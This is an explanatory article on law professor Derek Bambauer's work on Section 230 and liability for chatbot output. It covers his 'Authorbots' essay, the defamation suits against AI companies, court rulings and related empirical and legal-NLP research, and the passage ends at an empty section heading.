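# Derek Bambauer on liability for AI outputs and Section 230

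## Who is Derek Bambauer, and what does Section 230 protect?

Derek E. Bambauer is a law professor at the University of Florida who writes about internet law, cybersecurity and intellectual property. His main contribution to the debate over AI liability is "Authorbots" (2023), a short essay written with the computer scientist Mihai Surdeanu, which argues that Section 230 covers more chatbot output than most commentators think. Section 230 (47 U.S.C. § 230), a US statute enacted in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Congress wrote it with message boards in mind. Whether it also covers programs that generate text matters to the companies that run them and to people they describe falsely.

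### From software to law

Bambauer came to law from the software industry. After earning a Harvard degree in history and science, he worked as a systems engineer at Lotus Development, part of IBM, from 1996 to 2001. He finished Harvard Law School in 2004 and stayed for two years as a research fellow at Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet & Society. There he led a team in the OpenNet Initiative, an academic consortium that, according to his University of Florida faculty page, tested and studied internet censorship in countries such as China, Iran and Vietnam. Censorship has remained one of his subjects, including informal censorship by officials who pressure private companies.

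He then taught at Wayne State (2006–2008), Brooklyn (2008–2012) and Arizona (2012–2023) before moving to Florida in 2023. He sat on a White House working group on software liability in 2023 and 2024, and since 2025 he has been an academic affiliate of the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank that applies economic analysis to regulation. His background in engineering and censorship research shows in his legal writing, where he tends to ask what a rule will cost the firm that has to follow it and what that firm will delete to avoid the cost.

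### What Section 230 protects

When people talk about liability for what a chatbot writes, they most often have defamation in mind. A plaintiff must prove that the defendant, with the required fault, communicated a false statement of fact about them to at least one other person, and that the statement harmed their reputation. "This plumber charges too much" is an opinion and doesn't qualify, but "This plumber has a conviction for theft" does if it is false and the other elements are met. To show fault, a private person must generally prove at least negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. A public figure must prove actual malice, which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, whether or not they acted out of spite.

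Under long-standing law, a newspaper that prints a libellous letter is liable for it much as the letter's author is, while a bookstore is liable for a libellous book only if it knew, or had reason to know, what was in it. Early online services fitted neither description. In the New York case *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court treated CompuServe, which did not review what it carried, as a distributor like the bookstore, and CompuServe won. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York state court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it screened its message boards for offensive posts. Under these rulings, a service that screened posts took on more liability than one that did not.

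Congress answered with Section 230. Its central sentence provides that no "provider or user of an interactive computer service" shall count as "the publisher or speaker" of information that came from "another information content provider." Courts usually break this into three questions:

- Is the defendant a provider or user of an interactive computer service? Websites and apps qualify, and so does a person who forwards someone else's post.
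- Does the claim treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the information?
- Did the information come from a different information content provider?

A defendant who meets all three conditions wins, often before the expensive stages of a lawsuit begin. Whoever wrote the post remains liable. A companion provision protects services that remove material in good faith, so the statute covers both leaving material up and taking it down. In *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation Depends on Robust Section 230*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Inserra (2026) says ordinary users have so many places to speak and do business online because of these two protections.

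The third question is the hard one for AI. The statute defines an information content provider as any person or entity responsible, "in whole or in part," for creating or developing the information. The words "in part" mean that one piece of content can have several providers, including the service itself. A service that is one of the providers has no immunity for that content.

Two appeals court decisions did the most to define the statute's reach. The first was *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). Days after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts that joked about the attack, and gave Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the posts, received a flood of abuse and death threats. He complained to AOL, but more advertisements appeared. He sued under the bookstore theory of liability, arguing that AOL knew about the posts and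 had been too slow to act. The Fourth Circuit rejected that theory, reasoning that a distributor is one type of publisher and that Section 230 therefore shields both. It also worried that if every complaint created potential liability, a service would have to investigate each one or simply delete the post, and deletion would always be safer. Other courts followed *Zeran*. Justice Clarence Thomas questioned this reading in 2020, arguing that Congress wrote "publisher" and left distributors out. The dispute matters because under *Zeran* a service keeps its immunity even after the victim has told it about the falsehood.

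*Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008) marked the other boundary. Roommates.com matched people who had spare rooms with people who wanted them. To register, users had to disclose their sex, their sexual orientation and whether children would live with them, and to state their preferences on the same points, choosing from menus that the company had written. Fair housing groups sued for discrimination. The Ninth Circuit held that a service helps to develop content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. On this material contribution test, which most appeals courts now use, the company had no immunity for its compulsory questions or for the profiles and searches it built on the answers. It kept immunity for an open comments box in which users wrote whatever they liked, however discriminatory. (Four years later the same court decided that the housing laws did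 not cover the choice of a roommate at all, so the company won in the end.)

In the opinion's example, a website keeps its immunity if it corrects the spelling in a user's post, but loses it if it deletes the word "not" from a sentence reporting that someone did *not* steal a painting, because that edit creates the libel. The court also protected neutral tools, meaning services that have both lawful and unlawful uses but do not encourage the unlawful ones. An ordinary search engine is the standard case. A chatbot shares some features with both the search engine and the website that deletes "not."

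### Bambauer on the statute before chatbots

Bambauer had taken a position on Section 230 well before ChatGPT. In 2020, Joe Biden wanted to repeal it, and Donald Trump was threatening it to pressure social media companies. A Lawfare survey of that year's proposals sorted them into attacks on supposed political bias, removal of immunity for particular kinds of harmful content, and broader limits on when platforms could claim immunity. Bambauer opposed nearly all of these proposals in three essays for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

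In *How Section 230 reform endangers internet free speech*, published by Brookings in July 2020, Bambauer argued that sites will delete too much without immunity. If a politician threatens to sue over a user's post, the site can end the threat by deleting it, and it risks annoying only one user among millions. He added that Twitter received half a billion posts a day, and that such volume forces platforms to rely on software, which removes some posts it should keep and keeps some it should remove. New duties such as appeals and record-keeping, he wrote, would burden start-ups most. He thought platforms could not meet demands for political neutrality unless they filtered nothing. He also suspected that some of the reform bills' sponsors never meant to pass them and wanted only to frighten platforms into favouring a particular point of view.

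The October essay, Brookings' *Trump's Section 230 reform is repudiation in disguise*, criticized a Justice Department draft bill that Bambauer judged worse than outright repeal. He objected mainly to its definition of an information content provider, which would have covered anyone who solicited, funded, commented on or substantively contributed to someone else's material, so that a person who clicked "like" on a defamatory post might face a lawsuit. Under existing law, he wrote, the provider is the author or speaker, and a platform becomes one only in rare cases. It might require authors to include certain content, as when a rental site makes owners list the gender they will rent to (facts close to those of *Roommates.com*), or it might help write the content, as when an employee drafts some of it.

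That summary is a little narrower than the statute, which covers anyone partly responsible for developing the content. It also fits poorly with the position Bambauer took later, because if a language model takes the employee's place, the company that runs the model begins to look like a co-author. At the time of the summary, he warned of a related danger, that sympathetic courts could achieve much of what the Justice Department wanted without new legislation, just by reading "information content provider" more broadly.

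Brookings published the last of the three, *What does the day after Section 230 reform look like?*, in January 2021, two weeks after the attack on the US Capitol. In it, Bambauer predicted that repeal would bring many lawsuits, more cautious sites and higher costs, which the largest companies could absorb most easily. Courts would finally have to decide whether Twitter resembles a newspaper or a bookstore. But he expected online content to look much the same in the long run, because the First Amendment protects editorial choices and would block most new regulation. On this account, Section 230 mainly spares courts from deciding constitutional questions. His long-run prediction is more convincing for lawful but unpleasant speech than for defamation, because a defamation plaintiff who proves the higher level of fault the First Amendment requires can still recover damages.

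Brookings disclosed with the essays that it had received money from Facebook and Twitter, and with the last essay also listed Amazon, Apple and Google. It stated that its publications reflect only their authors' views. Many people disagree with Bambauer's views. An essay from Harvard's Ash Center, for example, blames the statute for a business model that rewards engagement at the expense of democratic debate. Legislative pressure also continues. Talking Points Memo's *Behind the Misguided Bipartisan Push to Muzzle Free Speech Online* criticises the Sunset To Reform Section 230 Act. Public Knowledge's *Assessing Section 230 Reform Proposals in the 119th Congress* describes another bill that would make immunity depend on a "reasonable process" for dealing with cyberstalking, the kind of condition Bambauer objected to in 2020.

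### Do people mind when an algorithm decides?

Bambauer has also done empirical work on AI, some of it with fellow law professor Michael Risch of Villanova. They suspected that legal scholars were calling for reform of algorithmic decision-making without finding out what the public thought of it. Bambauer said in the University of Arizona's *Algorithms are Making Many of Your Decisions* that technology "tends to be more mundane" than either its admirers or critics expect.

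Bambauer and Risch (2022) ran a survey experiment for *Worse Than Human?*. They recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, paid them fifty cents each and kept 3,971 usable responses. Each respondent read one of four scenarios: a bank loan for a car, a place in a promising clinical trial, a disputed traffic ticket, or a coffee shop's gift card for its customer of the month. The software randomly assigned each person a human or an algorithmic decision-maker, then described the error rates of both (high, low or unknown), their relative speed and price, and whether they would see private data. Respondents could then keep their assigned decision-maker or switch.

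| What respondents learned | Share choosing the algorithm |
|---|---|
| All conditions together | 52.2% |
| Both error rates unknown, price and speed equal | 35% |
| Price and speed equal, averaged over error rates | 38% |
| Algorithm faster, price equal | 47% |
| Algorithm offers a better price, speed equal | 57% |
| Algorithm both faster and better on price | 66% |

Price had the strongest effect. Even when respondents learned that the algorithm made many errors and the human made few, 34% chose the algorithm when it offered better terms, compared with 17% when it did not. Support also varied by scenario, from 58% for the loan to 44% for the traffic ticket. Access to private data made no measurable difference, which surprised the authors. The initial assignment mattered a good deal, as 62% of those who started with an algorithm kept it and 58% of those who started with a human kept the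 human.

Bambauer and Risch conclude that consumers prefer algorithms in a range of ordinary situations, but their study's design somewhat favoured the algorithm. It was cheaper or paid more in half the cases and was faster in half, while the human never had either advantage. The 52.2% figure is an average across these uneven offers, and on equal terms most people chose the human. The evidence is much stronger for the finding that people readily give up this preference for a human in return for money, speed or accuracy. However, the stakes were hypothetical, and the participants, who earn money through an online platform, may be unusually comfortable with software. Bambauer and Risch also left out decisions as grave as criminal sentencing, where they accept that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning may not apply.

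### Can a model judge a will?

Bambauer's work with Surdeanu began with a project on wills. They and two other Arizona computer scientists, Saumya Debray and Clayton Morrison, won a $748,328 National Science Foundation grant (award 2217215) for a framework for "smart contract" wills. A smart contract is a program that carries out the terms of an agreement automatically. Somebody has to check that a will's provisions are valid before putting it in that form, and the team wanted to know whether a language model could help.

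*Validity Assessment of Legal Will Statements as Natural Language Inference* (Kwak, Israelsen and colleagues, 2022), which Bambauer wrote with Surdeanu and others, presents a dataset of 1,014 items from 23 Tennessee wills. Each item combines a statement from a will, a legal rule and a condition, meaning a fact about the world when a court reviews the will. The condition can affect whether the statement is valid. For example, a will may properly name an executor, but the appointment may still fail if that person has been in prison, because Tennessee bars former prisoners from the role. The model had to decide whether the law and the condition supported the statement, refuted it or had no bearing on it. A law student whom Bambauer supervised labelled half of the items.

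The researchers trained eight models on half the data and tested them on 255 items. The best, a version of RoBERTa (a text-classifying model from 2019), got 96.9% right. It scored 84.3% on a stricter measure, group accuracy, which counts a group of items built from the same statement as correct only if the model gets every item right. Kwak and colleagues took the drop as a sign that the model's understanding was superficial, but the drop alone is weak evidence for this. The model got eight of the 255 items wrong and failed eight of the 51 groups, so each mistake fell in a different group.

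When they trained the same model without the legal rules, its accuracy fell to 57% and it got no group entirely right, so the original had evidently been using the law. But when they examined which words drove individual predictions, one wrong answer seemed to rest on "Making," "and" and "the." They told readers not to rely on the system for legal decisions.

These scores are now dated, since the models could classify text but not write it, and the paper came out a month before ChatGPT. The group soon published further studies. In *Transferring Legal Natural Language Inference Model from a US State to Another*, Kwak, Forte and colleagues found that a model trained on wills from Tennessee or Idaho mostly worked on wills from the other state. In *Information Extraction from Legal Wills*, Kwak, Jeong and colleagues tested GPT-4 on extracting names, relationships and bequests from 45 wills.

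More recently, Baratov, van Stein and Verberne (2026), in *Breaking Bureaucracy*, ran small open-weight models on the same data with no task-specific training. The best reached 90% on the Idaho wills and 84% on the Tennessee test items, still below the older specialist model's 96.9%. But those models run on inexpensive consumer hardware, and Baratov and colleagues did not test the much larger systems that the leading AI companies sell.

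## When does Section 230 cover what a chatbot writes?

In *Authorbots* (2023), Bambauer and Surdeanu argued that Section 230 would protect the companies that make, distribute and host ChatGPT from many claims, and that this was mostly a good thing. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, the legislators who drafted the statute, had already said publicly that it did not cover chatbots. Bambauer and Surdeanu's argument depends on where a false statement comes from, so they begin with how the program produces text.

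### An autocomplete tool "on steroids"

On their account, ChatGPT is a very elaborate autocomplete. It repeatedly predicts which token, a fragment of text roughly the length of a syllable, is likely to come next, given the question and the associations between words it has computed from its training corpus. Every word in a sentence may draw on different sources. The program has no model of why words belong together and no way to check whether a sentence is true. "People reason; GPTs regurgitate," they write. They compare what ChatGPT does to playing Mad Libs, in which players fill the blanks in a story they haven't seen, rather than chess.

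The user's questions also shape a chatbot's answers. Bambauer and Surdeanu point out that in the alarming conversation a *New York Times* reporter published with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, the answers became emotional only after the reporter's questions did. Similarly, a leading question is more likely than a neutral one to produce a defamatory answer.

If the program only rearranges other people's text, those people may be the information content providers under Section 230. The user may be one if their question prompts the false statement.

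### One false sentence, four origins

Suppose a chatbot writes, "Jane Roe, a plumber in Tucson, has a conviction for theft," but Roe is a private person with no criminal record. Bambauer and Surdeanu argue that whether Section 230 protects the company behind the chatbot depends on how the chatbot came to produce that sentence.

It may be an invention. Nothing in the training corpus connects Roe with theft, and the program has confused her with someone else or simply hallucinated. Here they concede that ChatGPT is probably responsible for the content, at least in part, so the immunity fails. (They doubt that Roe would win even then, because she would still have to prove fault.)

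The chatbot may instead have reworded someone else's claim, such as a neighbourhood blog's false report that a court had found Roe guilty of stealing from a customer. Bambauer and Surdeanu think the company is probably immune, since most courts treat summarizing and rewording as ordinary publisher's work and the program has added no new meaning. They cite *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), in which a Google search result showed a man's name right after words about indecency with a child. The words came from a legal database that listed two unrelated cases next to each other. The Sixth Circuit held that Google was immune.

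That immunity applies only if the chatbot preserves the source's meaning, and a paraphrase can easily change it. If the blog reported that police had *questioned* Roe about a theft, and the chatbot turned this into a conviction, the company is like the website in *Roommates.com* that deletes the word "not." Courts may also be less willing to grant immunity to a company that compiles facts about people. Goldman, in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, reports with some irritation a ruling that treated the data broker LiveRamp as a content provider of the dossiers it sold. The case did not involve a chatbot, but a chatbot that answers "Who is Jane Roe?" also compiles facts about a person.

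If the chatbot's sentence matches the blog's almost word for word, Bambauer and Surdeanu think the company's position is even stronger. A formalist judge might still call the program the author if it built the sentence from scratch, token by token, and happened to arrive at the same words. But they think nobody could prove this, because ChatGPT keeps no record of where its answers come from and logging the sources of every token would soon cost too much, so courts will probably treat the answer as retrieved. Bambauer and Surdeanu also see a useful incentive for the company, which can respond to Roe's complaint by searching its corpus, finding the blog post, claiming the immunity and deleting the post so that the error does not recur.

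This argument depends on Roe bearing the burden of proof. Courts usually treat Section 230 as an affirmative defence, which the defendant must prove. Missing records would then hurt the company, because it needs the blog post to show that the content came from another provider.

The hardest situation is the leading question. "Who is Jane Roe?" gets a harmless answer, but "Tell me about Jane Roe's theft conviction" gets the false sentence. Bambauer and Surdeanu knew of no similar case and thought that it could go either way. A court might find that the chatbot contributed materially to the falsehood. Against that, they cite the Tenth Circuit's opinion in *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), under which a service must specifically encourage what is offensive about the content. ChatGPT's makers know that it makes errors, they argue, but do not design it to defame anyone. (Accusearch itself lost. It sold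 people's private telephone records and had paid researchers to obtain them.)

Alternatively, a court might class the chatbot as a neutral tool and leave liability with the user. Bambauer and Surdeanu think this would depend on how often the program defames people in reply to neutral questions, and on whether judges see it as one more website feature or as something strange and new. Either way, courts would have to work out how much the user and the software each contributed, and plaintiffs might have to sue individual users alongside the company. Bambauer and Surdeanu admit that this makes the immunity more expensive to establish.

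Bambauer and Surdeanu also concede that a court might see ChatGPT's human trainers as helping to create or develop its answers, which "might well place OpenAI outside Section 230's safe harbors." These trainers, who are OpenAI employees or contractors, choose what goes into the corpus and rank answers so that ChatGPT learns to prefer some kinds over others. The concession could undo much of the paper's case, because trainers have shaped the model behind every answer. Bambauer and Surdeanu do not explain how it fits with immunity for restatements and copies. The material contribution test partly resolves the problem, since a trainer who rewards clear and polite answers has contributed nothing to the falsehood about Roe. It is harder to say that of a trainer who rewards a confident answer over "I don't know."

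Their policy argument is brief. Congress wanted interactive services to develop without fear of ruinous lawsuits, and they think ChatGPT should have the same protection, "particularly in its early development." They also think the risk of harm from defamatory answers is quite low, because few people took ChatGPT seriously.

### The complaints are mostly about inventions

Bambauer and Surdeanu concede that Section 230 probably does not protect against claims like those in the best-known defamation suits. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had invented an accusation of embezzlement against him. Ballard Spahr (2024) reported that OpenAI's motion to dismiss relied on the user's knowledge that the output was false and on the warnings in OpenAI's terms of use.

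Robert Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, sued Google over 22 statements that its AI tools allegedly produced between August and October 2025. They included accusations of sexual assault, abuse of a fictitious ex-wife and a guilty plea after a shooting. Starbuck alleges that the tools also made up the sources they cited. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a Delaware trial court refused to dismiss the case (Adams, 2026). Google had argued that Starbuck failed to plead publication, actual malice and damages. It did not argue Section 230, and the opinion does not discuss it. Companies leave out defences for many reasons, but this one would have been hard to make at this stage, because the court had to assume that the complaint was true and Starbuck alleges that the tools made up the statements entirely rather than repeating someone else's.

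Krista Baughman, one of Starbuck's lawyers, explained the plaintiff's view in the Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*. She wrote that if AI companies claim their chatbots merely "remix" existing text, the defence should fail whenever the plaintiff can prove that the falsehood did not exist anywhere before. Bambauer and Surdeanu would agree. Proving this would be hard, since Roe would have to show that a sentence does not appear in a vast body of text that the defendant controls.

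These suits do not refute *Authorbots*, because people may have less reason to sue a chatbot company over a restatement when they can sue the blogger. But Bambauer and Surdeanu claim that Section 230 will protect chatbots in "many cases" without a count of how many harmful answers repeat a source and how many have no source.

### What has changed since 2023

Several of their premises are now out of date, though the changes do not all support the same conclusion. One such premise is that "GPTs regurgitate." Developers now train models to work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering, and these models solve problems whose solutions appear nowhere in their training text. This weakens the case for immunity, which rests on the idea that the program repackages what other people wrote.

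Web search strengthens a company's case for immunity. Bambauer and Surdeanu stressed that ChatGPT, unlike Google, did not retrieve information, but chatbots now routinely search the web and link to pages. If an answer faithfully summarizes a linked blog post about Roe, the company can name the other provider, and the answer closely resembles Google's search result in *O'Kroley*. If the linked page doesn't contain the statement or doesn't exist, that is good evidence that the chatbot invented it. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (2024), a paper on Stanford Law School's website, concluded that any immunity analysis depends on such technical details. Immunity could therefore vary from sentence to sentence within an answer.

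Tracing an answer to its source has also become easier. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released OLMoTrace, a tool that takes an answer from one of the institute's models and finds matching passages in trillions of tokens of training text, usually within seconds. Because it searches for the words after the model has produced them, it needs none of the expensive logging that Bambauer and Surdeanu had in mind. A match proves that the words were in the corpus, but it doesn't prove that the model took them from there, and a paraphrase may produce no match. The tool also requires access to the corpus, which the largest AI companies keep private, so Roe would need a court order.

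A footnote in *Authorbots* sets aside liability for offline material, on the ground that ChatGPT learned only from text available on the internet. Developers have since trained models on offline material too. Anthropic, for example, bought and scanned millions of printed books. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), the Ninth Circuit extended the immunity only to material that its author had apparently provided for use online. So if the false story about Roe comes from a printed memoir, the company may have no immunity even for an exact copy.

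The policy argument has aged the most, because Bambauer and Surdeanu limited it to the early development of the technology and to a time when few people trusted its output ("at present"). By October 2025, OpenAI was reporting 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT. Starbuck's allegations, if true, show that some people take chatbot output seriously. He alleges that a woman asked him whether the assault allegations she had seen in a Google AI tool were true, and that someone else believed he had joined the Capitol riot.

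### Who disagrees, and about what

Eugene Volokh, a law professor who edits the journal that published *Authorbots*, set out the main case against immunity in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*. He argues that a program that produces a damaging accusation from text that contains none contributes materially to what makes the accusation unlawful. This is true even if every word came from somewhere else, because someone who copied each word of a libel from a different web page would still be its author. Volokh adds that readers trust a chatbot's answer as much as they trust the program, whereas they know that a blog post in search results is the blogger's.

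In a note, Volokh cites *Authorbots* and grants that a program that accurately restates its training data may still be immune. He and Derek Bambauer therefore agree about invented content and, more tentatively, about accurate restatements. They differ mostly on which of the two is typical and whether the immunity should reach further. Volokh has since put the point more broadly in *Can AI Libel You?* (July 2026), where he and Jane Bambauer discussed why Section 230 offers no protection for AI-generated content.

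Matt Perault, a technology policy scholar, reaches a similar legal conclusion with less enthusiasm. In *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT*, he argues that the statute does not cover certain uses of generative AI, but he fears the same costs that Bambauer predicted in 2020 for platforms without immunity, including censorship of lawful speech and a heavier burden on start-ups.

Cox told the *Washington Post* in 2023 that a service loses the immunity once it contributes to creating the content, so Section 230 "will not be a defense" for what ChatGPT creates. Wyden agreed. After users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, generated sexualized images of real people, he repeated to Gizmodo that chatbots have no protection "for content they generate" (*Section 230 Doesn't Cover Elon Musk's Ass*). Courts interpret the text and are not bound by what legislators say decades after a vote. Wyden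 seems to think the text leaves some doubt, since he told KLCC (2026) that he would like Section 230's coverage of AI tools to be clarified.

Jess Miers, then at the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, made the strongest case for immunity in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*. Courts had already protected search snippets and autocomplete suggestions, which software generates from other people's text. She compared ChatGPT to the open comments box in *Roommates.com*, because it produces nothing until a user types something and does not encourage unlawful requests. When a reader asked what would happen if a model drew a new conclusion, Miers replied that it was better to argue that the user creates the content than that the model remixes existing text. That argument suits a leading question but not "Who is Jane Roe?", where the user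 supplies a name and the accusation of theft comes from somewhere else.

Miers has since changed her mind. Now a law professor at the University of Akron, she told Reason, in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, that chatbots express their developers' "own editorial framing," which makes the developers partly creators and puts them outside Section 230. Her reasoning resembles what Bambauer and Surdeanu concede about human trainers. She now favours a new immunity for generative AI, and finds it hard to justify liability when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards.

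Louis Shaheen, a practising lawyer, reaches a conclusion similar to Bambauer and Surdeanu's. In an article summarized in The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms*, he finds that the statute's language shields chatbot companies because their output stems from users' prompts. He thinks this result is harmful and would make the immunity conditional on preventive measures.

### Can the model be "another" provider?

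Section 230 immunity applies only to content from *another* information content provider. When a chatbot invents the sentence about Roe, no blogger wrote it, so a company might argue that the model is the other provider and that the company merely carries its output.

In *Authorbots*, Bambauer and Surdeanu say that ChatGPT itself is probably the information content provider, and they call it a fiction to treat OpenAI as the speaker. Taken literally, this would give OpenAI immunity under Section 230. They clearly do not mean that, since they conclude that Section 230 does not apply, but they do not explain why the program's authorship counts as the company's.

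Volokh objects that Roe would then have no one to sue. In *Zeran*, the prankster who posted the T-shirt advertisements was liable in principle, even though nobody identified him. If the model is the provider, no such person exists. The statute also defines a provider as a "person or entity," and a program that cannot own money or appear in court fits neither term well. Bambauer and Surdeanu's view that ChatGPT is no more conscious than Clippy, Microsoft's old animated paperclip, supports treating the company as the provider. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly in a ruling that Techdirt reported in August 2026, holding that under federal hacking law, the person using an AI agent is the one who gains access to a computer, not the agent.

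The argument is stronger when two companies are involved. If a directory of local tradespeople runs a chatbot on OpenAI's model, OpenAI is a separate entity, so the directory has a reasonable claim to immunity unless its own instructions helped produce the falsehood. Roe can still sue OpenAI. According to a related argument in a statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee, a company should answer for what its own system generates, but a platform that merely hosts AI content posted by users may keep its protection.

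### Courts and Congress so far

Courts have not settled the question. In August 2026, *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, a survey by the law firm Crowell, still treated the use of Section 230 for generative AI output as an issue of first impression. The closest ruling concerns advertisements. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors said they had lost money on Chinese penny stocks after seeing fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the scammers had used Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool, which generates text and images to promote an advertiser's message. In March 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. The judge accepted that the tool would not have produced its wording without the scammers' ideas, but wrote that "that language is still the creation of Meta."

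This is close to the leading question that Bambauer and Surdeanu left open. The user supplied the fraudulent idea, the software elaborated it, and the court declined to call the software a neutral tool. On the same day, in *Suddeth v. Meta*, the same judge held Meta immune where the plaintiffs complained only that its algorithms had spread the scammers' advertisements. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, suggests reading *Bouck* to mean that the immunity covers verbatim material but nothing new that a model writes. On that reading, restatements would lose their protection too. The *Bouck* ruling does not go that far, because the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's tool had written some of the false statements, and a faithful paraphrase adds no falsehood. In June the judge dismissed the *Bouck* plaintiffs' case under federal securities law.

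Courts reached different results in two other 2024 decisions included in Crowell's survey. In *Ryan v. X Corp.*, a California federal court held that a platform keeps its immunity when it uses AI to moderate posts. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, the Third Circuit denied immunity for an algorithm that recommended a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" video to a child. Bambauer and Surdeanu had warned that courts in different parts of the country might disagree.

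AI companies differ on whether to claim Section 230 as a defence. Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, did not claim it when a mother sued over her son's suicide, and an expert told Fortune (2025) that this amounted to recognizing that the defence was probably not valid. But OpenAI raised it against the parents of Adam Raine, another teenager who died by suicide, according to Newser's *Parents Suing Over Teen's Suicide*. Three Tennessee teenagers have sued xAI over sexual images that Grok allegedly made from their photographs, and Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, expects their suit to test the statute.

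Even a company with a good claim to the immunity may now benefit less from it. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, describes an August 2026 decision in *California v. Meta*, where the Ninth Circuit held that a service cannot immediately appeal when a trial court denies it immunity. A chatbot company in California that loses on this point must go through the expensive stages of the lawsuit before a higher court can correct any error. Bambauer and Surdeanu's approach often cannot produce an early dismissal anyway, because it requires a close comparison of answers, sources and questions.

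In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a simpler rule, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have excluded generative AI from the statute, but it did not pass. Reason calls a blanket exclusion a mistake because the user's role and the developer's safeguards vary widely from case to case. Newer bills in both chambers, each called the Algorithm Accountability Act, would limit the immunity of certain social media platforms. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript Senate Commerce Hearing on 30 Years of Section 230* reports almost no sign of consensus on how to change the statute, which Congress last amended in 2018. Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's chair, once called for total repeal but now worries that it would lead platforms to censor more to avoid lawsuits.

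## Who should pay when a chatbot's false statement does harm?

A company that cannot use Section 230 may still win. Jane Roe, the plumber whom the chatbot called a thief, has to prove defamation, including fault. Bambauer and Surdeanu think that she would usually fail if the program invented the accusation, and that her winning would do little good.

### The case against making developers pay

Defamation requires at least negligence, but Bambauer and Surdeanu write that "measuring mental state is impossible when there is no mind." They also see no human decision behind the falsehood, because nobody at the company chose the words about Roe.

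The argument that a chatbot has no mind works better against claims of actual malice than against claims of negligence, because actual malice depends on what someone knew or suspected, while negligence depends mostly on what someone did. In a negligence case, a court compares the defendant's precautions with those a reasonable person would have taken, as a footnote in *Authorbots* more or less acknowledges. For example, a boiler's owner can be negligent for never inspecting it, even though the boiler has no mind.

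Bambauer and Surdeanu also argue that damages would deter almost nothing, because any chatbot that makes errors will eventually make one about a person. They say that using defamation law to prevent such errors "is to seek to command the tides," since all long programs have bugs.

A penalty might reduce errors, though it won't eliminate them, because developers evidently have some control over the error rate. Bambauer and Surdeanu note in their own footnotes that GPT-4 hallucinated less than earlier versions and that OpenAI used human feedback partly to reduce incorrect statements.

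Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot makes 10,000 damaging false statements about people each year, each doing $500 of harm on average. A $2 million filter would stop 9,000 of them. On the standard economic account of negligence, a company that goes without the filter is careless and should pay, because the filter would prevent $4.5 million of harm, more than it costs. A company that installs it owes nothing for the 1,000 errors that remain. A negligence rule can therefore give companies a reason to prevent errors without making them pay for the inevitable ones.

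Their better argument is in a footnote that compares chatbots with online platforms. They write that Congress protected platforms because the social benefits of user-generated content outweighed the harm from its inevitable errors. The same may be true of chatbots. But that doesn't explain why Roe should bear the loss when the company collects much of the benefit, and Bambauer and Surdeanu do not discuss compensation.

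Bambauer and Surdeanu also worry about plaintiffs who avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued after three people died in a high-speed car crash. Snapchat's Speed Filter let users display their speed on a photo or video, and users seemed to believe the app would reward them for going very fast. The Ninth Circuit let the suit proceed because it treated Snap as the designer of a dangerous product, not as the publisher of anyone's post. Bambauer and Surdeanu think such claims would "eviscerate" the immunity if courts generally allowed them. They say the court helped plaintiffs plead around the statute, though the court denied doing so.

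The decision in *Lemmon* is easier to defend than they allow, because Snap could have removed the filter without reading or deleting any user's message. That is harder to say of an algorithm that chooses which posts to show. Still, the theory has gained ground. Snap settled in 2023, and OPB's *Verdicts against Meta and Google may bring a new era* (2026) describes courts as increasingly open to design claims. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* reports that a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube had designed their platforms defectively and failed to warn families that the platforms were addictive.

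But the objection to *Lemmon* does little to help a company whose chatbot made up the claim about Roe, because the company probably has no Section 230 immunity for her to plead around.

### When the user may be liable

Bambauer and Surdeanu think that a user whose leading question produced the false sentence may well be liable. That user would be an information content provider and so would have no immunity under Section 230. But Roe would face two hurdles.

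To hold the user liable, a plumber whom a chatbot falsely accused of theft would have to show that the user communicated the accusation to someone else. Posting it on a neighbourhood forum would count, but reading it alone would not. Bambauer and Surdeanu suggest that letting someone read it over the user's shoulder would also count. She would also have to prove that the user was at fault. A rival plumber who made up the theft, steered the chatbot into repeating it and posted the answer knew that it was false, while a customer who asked a neutral question and believed the answer may have been careless at worst.

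That customer may even be immune. Section 230 protects users as well as companies when they pass on information from another provider, and if the chatbot invented the conviction, that provider is the AI company. User liability therefore makes sense for people who deliberately get a chatbot to produce a libel. But when someone innocently repeats a chatbot's false statement, Roe has no one to sue unless she can sue the company.

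### Looking for fault in the company's conduct

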